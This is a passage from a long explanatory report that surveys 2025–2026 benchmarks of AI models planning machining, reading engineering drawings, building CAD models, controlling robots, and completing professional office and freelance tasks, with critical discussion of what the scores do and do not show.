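The 2026 models required a bar that could be clamped properly, whereas Gemini's 2025 plan placed the clamp over the hole to be drilled next. Some of this difference is probably real progress, but the tests are too different to show how much. Andy's parts need only a lathe, and simple arithmetic shows whether a bar is long enough. Karvonen's rod also needs a mill, and the planner has to picture which surfaces the clamp covers in each position. Andy also rewrote the instructions several times so that errors would reflect the models' ability rather than unclear wording.

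A mark scheme also favours plans that resemble its author's. Andy's checks penalise plans that leave out a tailstock (the support for the free end of the part), but Karvonen thinks a tailstock is often the wrong choice for his rod. Both may be right about their own parts, but another machinist might accept some of the plans they rejected. Neither reports using a second marker, giving a human machinist the same test, or cutting any metal from an AI's plan.

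One impossible plan for a routine part is enough to show that a model is unreliable, but tests this small can't establish how often it fails. If a model fails all ten runs on one part, its true success rate on that part could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and more runs on the same part would reveal little about other parts.

Neither Karvonen nor Andy appears to have published a rerun with late-2026 models. The newer evidence comes from larger benchmarks that each cover one stage of the work: reading the drawing, building the 3D model, or writing the machine's program.

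### Reading the drawing

An engineering drawing shows a part from several sides. A circle in the front view may be a hole or a raised stub, and the reader has to find the matching lines in another view to know which. *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents about 21,000 questions on 3,281 mechanical drawings and tests models on a tenth of the collection, without tools. Gemini 3 Pro answered 77% correctly and GPT-5 75%. Gemini was right on 98% of questions about text and tables, but on only 58% of those that required matching one view to another.

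Some of this weakness came from a lack of training on this kind of question. Kou and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on other questions from the same collection. Its score rose from 60% to 85%, higher than that of any of the large models. These percentages are approximate because many of the reference answers came from a vote among other language models.

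*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on whole drawing sheets and marked an answer correct only if every essential element was right. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 11 models, scored 59% on the mechanical drawings. In a sample of errors, nearly half came from misunderstanding how different parts of the drawing relate to each other, and only 12% came from misreading a local detail.

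Models nevertheless did better when they could see more detail. Showing four models four enlarged sections along with the full sheet raised their average score from 36% to 49% across mechanical, architectural and transport drawings. An agent that can zoom in may therefore do better than a model that sees the page only once. Li and colleagues also did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two newer models that lead the tests of computer-aided design.

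### Building and changing the 3D model

Engineers turn drawings into computer-aided design (CAD) models, which usually store the steps that produced the shape as well as the shape itself. If an engineer makes a plate longer, any holes whose positions depend on its length should move too. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks in FreeCAD, a free CAD program. Each task's score combines the accuracy of the shape with the number of specified dimensions that are right.

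On the 40 tasks that start from a drawing, Opus 5.5 averaged 85% in September 2026, up from 63% for its predecessor, Opus 5, with the same scaffold software. This is rapid progress on a skill that Karvonen had found almost entirely missing 17 months earlier. However, the average includes partial credit. For 34 of the 40 drawings, none of the 13 systems produced a perfect model.

The systems did much worse when they had to build a part from a description and then produce an altered version. GPT-6 Astra had the best average, 44%, and every system scored zero on five of the 30 tasks. The strict scoring may penalise a correct shape whose surface is divided into faces differently from the reference, so Chen and colleagues' figures may understate what the systems can do.

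Other evidence points to editing as a weakness. *BenchCAD* (2026), an account by one of the benchmark's makers, reports that frontier models get the outline of a part roughly right but miss threads and rounded edges, and are weakest at editing. At the software company Autodesk, McCarthy and Perrett (2026) tested models on change requests from professional designers. As of July 2026, they found the models improving but still far below the designers' level. Editing matters because most CAD work is adapting existing designs.

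*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-6 Astra more closely on a few dozen cases from engineering practice. In six of the eight cases that started from drawings, every part it built was a valid solid, meaning its surfaces closed without gaps or crossings. That is a marked improvement on the research systems of 2025. *Position* (Kimmel, Rehman and colleagues, 2025) found that systems that rebuilt CAD models gave invalid objects more than 80% of the time on complex parts, although they started from scanned or meshed shapes rather than drawings.

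A valid solid can still be the wrong part. In three of the eight drawing cases, several parts had to fit together. The parts fitted in one case, overlapped in another, and could not be assembled in the third because structures were missing and dimensions were wrong. In a separate test, Zou and colleagues had Astra rebuild 11 existing shapes as editable models, then changed the models' dimensions. Only four of the 11 models were valid and survived all ten changes. In one failure, making a housing deeper filled in its holes.

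The test closest to machining asked Astra to list the features to be cut, such as holes, slots and pockets. Its list was correct for three of six parts. On one complex part, it counted two separate holes as one. It also mistook the outside of a cylinder for a hole, which would lead a planner to try to drill a surface that needs turning or milling. Each case took between 24 minutes and two hours.

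Astra could also inspect and revise its models, which the models in Andy's self-review could not do with a real shape. This helped in some cases, but the errors fluctuated between revisions and sometimes grew. One reason is that changing one dimension can affect several other features, so a repair in one place can cause a fault elsewhere.

### From the 3D model to the machine program

The largest recent test of machining itself is *MillBill*, published in November 2026. It took 100 parts from a public library and specified a block, its material (metal or plastic) and a list of cutters for each. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 worked as agents that could write and run their own code. They had to return G-code, the list of movements a CNC machine follows, with a budget of $2 per part and no feedback on the result. MillBill's own agent combines a much smaller language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with geometry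 software that simulates each program and allows up to three attempts.

Counting good and bad parts from the published scores gives a different picture from the average:

| System | Average surface within 0.1 mm | Parts at 100.0% | Parts below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 agent | 83.0% | 14 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra agent | 94.3% | 29 of 99 | 18 of 99 |
| *MillBill* | 97.4% | 1 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

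Astra made far more flawless parts than MillBill, but also more bad ones, including one with only 1% of its surface correct. The general-purpose agents made mistakes mainly when a part had to lie on its side for some of the cuts, which means converting every coordinate. Of the 100 parts, 90 need more than one set-up. MillBill rarely failed badly but nearly always left some small area out of tolerance. That area might be a ridge that a machinist can file off or a missing hole, so a shop can't choose between the systems based only on the percentage of the surface that is correct.

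The comparison also favours MillBill because Astra received no simulation results. Nobody has yet reported how Astra would do with the same simulator and three attempts. But feedback is not enough for a weak model. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote its own geometry code, it got only 8% of the surface right on the parts that could be scored, even after two rounds of simulator feedback, while leaving those blocks uncut would have scored 11%.

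The simulation does not cover thread-cutting or the main problems in Gemini's plans for the brass rod, which were clamping, bending and vibration. Astra's 94% is good evidence that a general-purpose model can work out most of the tool movements for a typical milled part, but it does not show whether the same model would avoid mistakes such as putting a clamp over the cross-hole.

### Giving each sub-problem its own software

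CloudNC makes the software that MSP Manufacturing uses. According to Kahn, the company trained small AI models to each solve one of the 30 or so sub-problems and combined them with conventional software, rather than relying on one general model to plan the whole part. The program starts from a 3D computer model, which avoids errors in reading a drawing. It runs through hundreds or thousands of ways to make the part, discards the inefficient ones, refines the best and writes the instructions for the machine. CloudNC took eight years to develop this.

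Dividing the work helps because a program can calculate or check the answers to many of the smaller questions. Software can compute whether a cut needs more power than the machine has, and it will give the same answer every time, which a language model may not. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models routinely invent numerical values. It describes a process-planning system from the University of Connecticut that makes the model look up those values in a structured store of facts. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to the machine's code, adding a layer of formal mathematics to ensure that the program is safe.

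The sub-problems are hard to solve separately because they affect one another. A longer cutter reaches deeper but vibrates more, and a clamp that holds the part more firmly may cover a surface that needs cutting. It therefore makes sense to compare thousands of complete plans instead of solving each sub-problem once. The engineers also have to think of the sub-problems in advance, whereas a general model can at least attempt a part nobody anticipated.

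*MillBill* gives a rough measure of how well specialised software works without a language model. With the language model switched off, the system still had its geometry software, standard machining rules and a small neural network that recognises features, and the average fell only from 97.4% to 97.0%. The language model improved 43 parts and made 23 worse. In one improvement, it removed a deburring pass that was cutting into the part, which raised the share of the surface within tolerance from 92% to almost 100%.

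No comparable independent test of CloudNC's product seems to exist. The data the company needs is hard to get, because shops keep their programs to themselves and almost never record failed approaches, so it runs its own 15-person factory in Essex and learns from the parts it makes there for paying customers. By June 2025 it had hundreds of customers, mostly small and medium-sized American machine shops. That suggests the software is useful, but it doesn't show how often its programs are right the first time. The drop in programming time that MSP's president reported, from 90 minutes to 22, was for one of the shop's quicker parts, and he gave no figure for the parts that take a day to program.

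The machinist still has to refine the program and do all the physical work. A person also makes some of the most important decisions before the software starts. In MillBill's tests, the task includes the metal block, so someone would already have decided to buy a bar four times too thick for the brass rod.

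## Controlled tests of AI in charge of robots

Even with a flawless machining plan, someone still has to carry the brass bar to the lathe and clamp it. A robot arm can do both if the bar always lies in the same place. Researchers have been testing whether AI can work out new movements each time when the bar's position varies. The results depend heavily on how the AI model is connected to the robot.

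### Four ways to drive a robot

The most direct way for a language model to control a robot is to set the motor forces itself. It receives sensor readings and perhaps a camera image, returns a force for each motor, and repeats this until the task is over. Controlling an arm is usually easier because the model only chooses where the hand should go next, and standard software works out the joint movements.

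A model can also write a control program that reads the sensors and drives the motors without further input from the model. Or it can train a controller by designing a reward and using it to train a small neural network in simulation. The least demanding option is to supervise a controller that someone else has trained. The model gives instructions such as "walk forward" or "pick up the plate", and the controller handles balance and grip.

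A major reason to avoid direct control is that language models are slow. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a study for Anthropic, estimated that keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes a command about every 12 milliseconds. Language models that answered without extended reasoning managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. A robot that started to tip over would be on the floor before the next command arrived. The other three approaches avoid this problem because something faster runs between the model's decisions.

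### What Anthropic's study found in July 2026

Berman and colleagues tested twelve models on simple balancing problems and on a simulated four-legged robot, humanoid and arm. They also ran a few trials with a real four-legged robot. For direct control of the simulated legged robots, they paused the simulation while the model generated each response, so those results show what the models could do if they were fast enough.

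The composite score ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4, the weakest model, to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest. The score averages many kinds of results, including how long a robot stays balanced, so 0.389 doesn't mean that Mythos Preview completed 39% of the tasks.

The humanoid, with 29 joints, was the hardest to control. No model got it to stand up from a collapsed pose. The four-legged robot has only 12 joints, and several models wrote programs that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, which was long enough to count as stable. These skills were fragile. Opus 4.6 never got the four-legged robot to stand when the starting positions included lying on its back.

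A slow model can still control a robot arm bolted to a table, because the arm can't fall over. Berman and colleagues gave each model 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, with five attempts at each. The models chose the hand's movements from camera images and gripper readings. They completed between 0 and 5.5% of the attempts, with Mythos Preview doing best at 11 successes in 200. Newer models got further before failing and were more likely to reach and touch the right object.

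Much of the difficulty lay in judging positions. Berman and colleagues gave the model a cursor it could move over the gripper camera's image to identify the object at any point and its distance. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects contained similar information but hardly helped. Extra reasoning time also hardly helped most models.

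Models did better when they steered the four-legged robot through a pretrained walking controller. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on a set of eleven navigation tasks. The models still lost track of the robot's position, and none could guide the real robot once around an office corridor. In one run, Opus 4.6 detected a small bin, judged that it was safely to the left, then walked the robot straight into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

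### How a VLA learns to move

The pretrained controllers for arms and hands are often vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images directly into movements. A VLA usually starts as an ordinary model trained on images and text, so it already connects the word "plate" with what a plate looks like. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the American start-up Physical Intelligence built its VLA, π0.7, on an open Google language model with 4 billion parameters and added a network of 860 million parameters to generate the movements.

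The next stage uses recordings of robots at work. Each recording combines an instruction, the camera and joint sensor readings, and the movement that followed, and the model learns to produce similar movements in similar situations. Companies also collect videos of people. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the robot maker Figure is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores. After the first month, Figure announced a sixfold rise in its robots' success at chores. That could mean going from 2% to 12% or from 16% to 96%, so the multiple alone is not enough to judge whether a robot is useful.

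Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of one task or one robot. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that the hardest tasks still needed fine-tuning as of February 2026. They also cite a large comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, in which a pretrained model, once fine-tuned, did at least as well as models trained for a single task on nearly every task.

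The broad training makes a large difference. The Robot Report gives figures from Generalist, another robot-learning company, for six tasks. Models trained from scratch on these tasks succeeded 19% of the time on average. Generalist's first pretrained model, GEN-0, reached 64% after fine-tuning, and its successor GEN-1 reached 99%.

Pretraining also reduces the time and data needed to move a skill to a new machine. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that Google DeepMind's smaller VLA, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. But it doesn't become reliable that quickly. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists final success rates of 53% and 76% on two robots that were new to it, and a limited ability to handle unfamiliar tasks and robots with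 many joints.

### Why a supervisor can make a VLA worse

Berman and colleagues paired each language model with a VLA called MolmoAct on the same 40 kitchen tasks, to combine the language model's understanding of the task with the VLA's ability to move the arm. At each step, MolmoAct proposed a movement, which the language model could accept, change or replace. Every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, although every language model did far better than it had when controlling the arm by itself.

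The supervisors interfered with movements that would have worked. Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study overall, did worse here than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode the VLA too often.

Simple arithmetic shows why it is hard to improve on a good controller. Suppose a VLA alone completes a share *v* of its tasks. A supervisor rescues a share *r* of those it would have failed and spoils a share *s* of those it would have completed. The supervisor helps only if

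(1 − *v*)*r* > *vs*.

If the vision-language-action (VLA) model succeeds 90% of the time, a supervisor improves the overall success rate only if the share of failures it rescues (*r*) is more than nine times the share of successes it spoils (*s*). For example, a supervisor that rescues half of the failures but spoils one in ten successes gains five tasks in a hundred and loses nine.

Berman and colleagues also devised three tasks that MolmoAct, the VLA, never completed alone, so a supervisor could not make its results worse. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 sometimes succeeded on these tasks, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the results suggest that a supervisor should mostly leave the VLA alone on familiar work and take over on new work, which requires it to recognise which kind of work it is facing.

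Google DeepMind divides the work differently. Its planning model works out the steps of a task and leaves the movements to a vision-language-action model (VLA), as Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces the company's test results. In one test, the planner had to look at a task in progress and identify which of five stages it had reached. It was right 57% of the time, the best score of the models compared, so it would often misjudge whether the VLA needed help.

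### Results from the leading VLAs

The most impressive reliability figures are for tasks the robots have practised. The results below come from the companies' own tests, except for the speed of Figure's robot, which Rivière and Denain estimated from its video. RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026) reports the speed of GEN-1, IoT Tech News covers its successor, and Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the numbers from DeepMind's charts.

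| System | Success on the company's own tasks | Speed | Longest run reported | Unfamiliar tasks or robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, GEN-1 (April 2026) | 99% on average over six tasks | Assembles a box in 12.1 seconds (about 34 for its predecessor) | Over an hour sorting car parts into kits | GEN-1.5 (August 2026): 59% on average over ten tasks after one demonstration |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini Robotics 2 (July 2026) | 46–76% for a humanoid picking things up, 74–90% for arms with two-fingered grippers | Needs to improve, according to the company | Sequences of several minutes | Smaller on-device model: 53% and 76% on two new robots |
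| Figure, humanoid sorting packages (reviewed February 2026) | About 95% | About a quarter of a worker's speed | One hour, uncut | None shown |

The figures can't be used to rank the companies, because each chose its own tasks. Generalist said some complex tasks fell short of 99%, especially at a useful speed (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Generalist reports that GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time would have about a one in 70 million chance of doing that. Either GEN-1 was much more reliable than 99% at packing blocks, or the run included failures that nobody had to fix. If it included failures, their type matters, because a robot that drops a block and picks it up again needs no attendant, but one that leaves a bad box on the line needs an inspector.

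Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. They point out that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day, though this is true mainly of the faster robots. In 20 hours, a robot working at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of a person's work, while one working at a tenth of human speed does two.

Outside the laboratory, Physical Intelligence's earlier π0.6 model ran a laundry robot without help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). That leaves about 38 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the next model matched versions trained for single tasks and could combine skills in new ways. For example, it could use unfamiliar kitchen appliances and fold laundry with a robot for which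 the company had no laundry recordings.

The company's researchers found that success on a new task can depend on how the instruction is worded. One of them told BusinessGhana that in an early experiment with an air fryer, the robot succeeded 5% of the time. After the researchers spent about half an hour improving the explanation, it succeeded 95% of the time. This helps factories, because rewording an instruction costs much less than collecting new recordings. But a single success rate may partly reflect how well someone wrote the prompt.

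### When the objects move

A VLA can score high on a familiar benchmark despite having learned little. Two older VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, complete more than 90% of the standard tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated arm tasks. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports that both scored 0% on a modified version that changes the positions of the objects or the task itself, and that the newer π0.5 averaged 13%. A robot controlled by one of these VLAs would be little better than a programmed one at picking up a brass bar that had rolled a few centimetres.

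Some newer VLAs adapt better than that. Rivière and Denain found that Physical Intelligence's models could fold laundry and tidy up in unfamiliar homes with unfamiliar objects. But Rivière and Denain describe this as exceptional. For most of the tasks they reviewed, nobody had shown that a robot could transfer its skill to a new object or place.

Chu and colleagues also tested an approach without any robot training. They connected Claude Code, a programming agent, to ROS 2, the standard software for controlling robots, and gave it documentation and a few basic tools. In nearly every attempt, the agent wrote programs to process the sensor data, such as turning the depth camera's readings into coordinates for the hand. With Claude Opus 5 as its model, it completed 87% of the modified LIBERO tasks. On another benchmark of seven arm tasks, it completed 99%, compared with 83% for programs written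 by human experts.

It did much worse on simulated kitchen tasks that combine several skills and require the robot to move around. It completed 28% of the kitchen tasks that were unfamiliar to the trained models, compared with 5% for a specialised VLA.

### General-purpose models since July 2026

The direct-control results in Anthropic's study went out of date within months. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested seven newer agents that chose a robot arm's movements themselves. A task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved all five easy short tasks, such as opening a drawer and pouring, and two of the five hard short tasks, such as inserting a tube and wiping up a spill. The other six agents solved none of the hard short tasks. On hard tasks with several stages, Astra reliably completed only 22% of the stages.

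Four of the other agents nearly always identified the right object but completed no more than 30% of the tasks designed to test identification. These models are therefore much better at identifying an object than at picking it up.

Better models account for only part of the improvement since July. Diao and colleagues let agents process sensor data with their own tools, whereas Berman and colleagues had switched such tools off. Astra solved 40% of the easy short tasks when it had only colour images and the position of the arm, and all of them when it also had force, speed and depth readings.

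*VIA* (2026) kept the agent software the same and changed only the model. The success rate rose from 38% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 73% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% with GPT-6 Astra. The project's tests include both real and simulated robots, but the tasks are fairly simple, and a successful attempt usually cost a few dollars, which is expensive for moving a few objects. The agents are also slow. In the tests by Diao and colleagues, Astra took 11.5 minutes per attempt on average, and the other agents took 19 to 24.

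The broadest test so far, *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), assembled 1,156 simulated tasks for 47 robots and ran eight agents on the 456 judged hard. The agents could drive the robot directly, write a program or train a controller. Under conditions resembling those of a real robot, with only sensor readings and usually no second chance, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of these tasks and the next best, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 25%. The rates would be higher over all 1,156 tasks, because the hard set excludes those that another model, GPT-6 Luna, could already solve.

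They also gave Astra two advantages that a real robot lacks, the exact position of every object and unlimited restarts. On the 391 tasks used for this comparison, its success rate was 28% with neither, 45% with the positions, 53% with restarts and 68% with both. Restarts helped most at precise steps, such as fitting two parts together, where exact positions hardly helped. This suggests that the agent succeeds by trying a movement, seeing it fail and adjusting. In one failure, Opus 5.5 tried to push the front guard onto a fan while holding the guard at least 36 degrees off its axis, although it fits only within 5 degrees. Depending on restarts is a serious weakness in machining, because each failed attempt can ruin a bar or break a cutter.

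Timing also still affects results. On 54 tasks involving moving objects or opponents, Astra solved 23 when the simulation waited for it and 17 when the simulation kept running. In 97% of the sampled attempts, the agents wrote programs to cope with the time pressure.

In a simulated football match between humanoids, the agents under realistic conditions won only when they had trained a controller. Astra won 10–8 with a trained controller and lost 3–13 with a walking program it had written by hand. The agents could train controllers because Wang and colleagues had supplied a graphics processor, a training library and an example. Even so, the result is a marked advance on July, when no model tested could get a humanoid to stand up.

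Newer models are ahead of those in the November exam. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published on 23 November by a company that ranks robot-control systems, attributes rapid gains to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. On the five benchmarks Playground has tracked longest, the best system succeeded at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Playground also says that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

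In *Robot-Use Agents*, MIT researcher Isola (2026) points out that a language model running in a data centre could control many kinds of robot without special training for each. An old factory arm might gain new abilities through a software update. But in September 2026, Isola considered dedicated systems far better and named delay and reliability as the remaining problems with language models.

### Hands, touch and wear

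Software can't make up for everything a robot's body lacks. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) lists what stands between current robots and general-purpose ones, starting with hands. A human hand can move in roughly two dozen independent ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match it in one respect, with up to 27 independent movements or thousands of sensors in a fingertip. According to Newman, none matches its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

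Durability is especially hard to achieve. Newman writes that no company has made touch sensors this small that can withstand heavy use. In an interview published in July by the British research funder ARIA (2026), the makers of a touch sensor said that sensors that do well in the laboratory can still wear out too quickly, give inconsistent readings or be hard to install. They added that researchers hadn't settled on one way of sensing touch. A sensor in a machine shop would also have to survive coolant and sharp metal chips.

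The lack of touch matters most when the camera can't see what is happening, and a gripper usually hides the surface it is holding. A machinist closing a clamp can feel whether the bar has seated properly or is slightly tilted. A robot without a good sense of touch has to infer this from the motors or check it afterwards.

Google DeepMind's results for a five-fingered hand show that robot dexterity is still uneven. Humanoid Guide reports that the hand succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Utomo says unscrewing tolerates a loose grip, whereas screwing in requires the robot to keep the bulb aligned while turning it. The hand sealed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts. Arms with simple two-fingered grippers managed precise insertions 90% of the time. The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that grippers are better, but a factory that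 needs only insertions has little reason to pay for a five-fingered hand.

Many of these failures may still come from the software. DeepMind also tested its planning model with a person steering the robot remotely instead of a VLA. According to Utomo, the success rate was 74% with the person and 60% with the VLA. The gap suggests that better control of movement could raise the success rate of existing robots, although the person may also have compensated for unclear instructions.

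Newman's list includes problems beyond the hands, such as strength, battery life and the risk of falling. Wheels make these easier to manage, but wheeled robots struggle with stairs and awkward spaces, which is usually acceptable on a flat factory floor. The problem of hands is harder to avoid. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose company built the factory robots Baxter and Sawyer, recalls that getting a robot to handle objects was already very hard in 1961.

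### What a demonstration video leaves out

Much of the public evidence about robots comes from short videos released by robot manufacturers. Newman recommends ignoring these videos as a measure of progress, because a video may show the only success in 100 attempts. If a robot succeeds one time in ten, a company that films 22 attempts has a 90% chance of recording at least one success.

The setup of a demonstration can also make the task easier for the robot. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from Berkeley that appears to assemble a simple IKEA shelf. It positions the planks, but a person does all the screwing, and the last plank has special handles for the robot to grip. In another demonstration, by Physical Intelligence, a robot unlocks a door with a key. It turns the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its training included that particular lock. Opening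 a familiar lock still takes precision, but it doesn't show that the robot can open unfamiliar ones.

Video editing can hide a robot's slowness and failures. Rivière and Denain had trouble estimating how fast one robot put earphones into their case because the video kept changing speed. Cuts between camera angles are also a warning sign because they can hide a mistake or help from a person.

Public competitions give companies less control over what viewers see. Newman saw impressive feats and many spectacular failures in a few videos from the World Humanoid Robot Games. Long, uncut recordings also help. Rivière and Denain saw Figure's robot struggle and recover in an hour-long recording of package sorting, and estimated that it was about four times slower than a worker. The recording didn't show how the robot would handle other types or sizes of package.

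## Tests on professional office and freelance work

In most office work, an AI agent receives files and sends files back, so the problems of grippers and clamps don't arise. The two best-known tests of such work gave very different results in autumn 2025. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against experienced professionals. On the Remote Labor Index, the collection of freelance projects that includes the apartment design, the same model had an automation rate of 1.7%. The best scores have since risen to about 74% on GDPval and about 41% on the Remote Labor Index.

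### GDPval: single office tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Nine sectors each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and *GDPval* covers the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each one. These occupations include lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and order clerks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task comes with a professional's finished version.

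In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a guide for colleagues on booking stays at the club. The model receives one document with the steps and another with screenshots, and must return a well-designed PDF. The steps are already written down, so the model only has to select, arrange and format the material.

The published GDPval scores come from 220 of the tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation rank unlabelled work, and each comparison takes over an hour. Every model did each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best win-or-tie rate, 47.6%. In an update that Patwardhan and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, several models were above 50% and the top one reached about 74%. Epoch AI points out that the public leaderboard also has a stricter rate that counts only wins. A GDPval percentage is therefore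 ambiguous unless the rate is specified.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because the models have recognisable habits. Grok, for example, sometimes referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Random grading would give any model a score of about 50%, so this kind of disagreement tends to raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones.

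When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. If those proportions hold for all of GPT-5's losses, about one in 55 of all its deliverables would have been catastrophic. An average score doesn't show that risk, and a firm would have to check every deliverable to find the catastrophic ones.

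Checking and redoing the AI's work takes up most of the time it saves. A professional needed 404 minutes per task on average, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review the AI's version. GPT-5 produced its version 90 times faster than the professional. But if the expert reviews it and redoes the task whenever it falls short, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of comparisons, the same process was slower than working without AI. At a success rate of 74% and the same review time, it would be about 1.85 times as fast. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this arithmetic does not account for catastrophic mistakes.

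Newer GDPval results mostly compare models with one another instead of with people. The newsletter item *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 scored 1861 on GDPval-AA v2, over 100 points above Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. The lead is clear progress, but the scores don't show how often either model would beat a professional.

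### The Remote Labor Index: whole commissions

The projects in the Remote Labor Index come from 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. Three evaluators judge each AI deliverable by majority vote. In the first results from Mazeika and colleagues, in October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of the collection's $143,991, so they were cheaper than average.

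Many of the failures were crude. In roughly 400 evaluations, 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files and 15% were inconsistent, with some having several faults. Examples included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

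By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on the Index, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports these figures and comes from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the Index. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also lists 15.8% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could assess before the US government restricted access to the model. Counting the other 22 as failures would give 14.6%.

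Four months later, the best score had more than doubled. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, reached 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes this score from Anthropic's launch comparison, which also lists Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, a difference of one project. With 240 projects, chance can move a score of 41.3% by about six points either way, so Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be luck.

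Better models explain only part of the rise up to July, because the Center for AI Safety had also improved the scaffold. The Center ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents sold by the models' makers, and let them click and type in more than 30 professional programs for up to 24 hours per project. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whereas Scale Labs reports a $30 limit for the first tests.

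At these budgets, whether an attempt is worthwhile depends on the project's price. By the formula for trying AI first, a 41.3% chance of success on the median $200 project is worth about $83 to the buyer, so an attempt that used the full $150 allowed for Fable 5 would lose money. On a project at the average price of $633, the same chance is worth about $261. That would cover the $150 and leave $111 for checking, which buys a little over two hours of an expert's time at the rates in GDPval. These figures hold only if AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, which was not true of Manus.

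### An engagement ring with a different stone

One project in the Index is to redesign a client's engagement ring. The ring has an emerald-cut stone, which is a rectangle with trimmed corners. The client wants a marquise cut instead, which is a long oval with a point at each end. The brief comes with a photograph of the ring and a table of specifications. The designer has to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic images of the new ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

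Swapping one stone for the other in the model also means changing the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, to suit its shape. An emerald cut has four corners to grip, but a marquise has two fragile points, which jewellers usually protect with V-shaped prongs. The designer also has to rebuild the rest of the ring closely enough that the client still recognises it, and both images have to show the same ring as the model.

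Fable 5's ring design was much better than those of earlier models and looked right at a glance. But the Center for AI Safety found that its simple rounded prongs looked unprofessional, and did not consider it acceptable as finished work. The design might well have passed a checklist, since it included a marquise stone, a 3D model and images in both kinds of gold. A client who wanted the ring made would probably have had to pay a designer to redo the setting.

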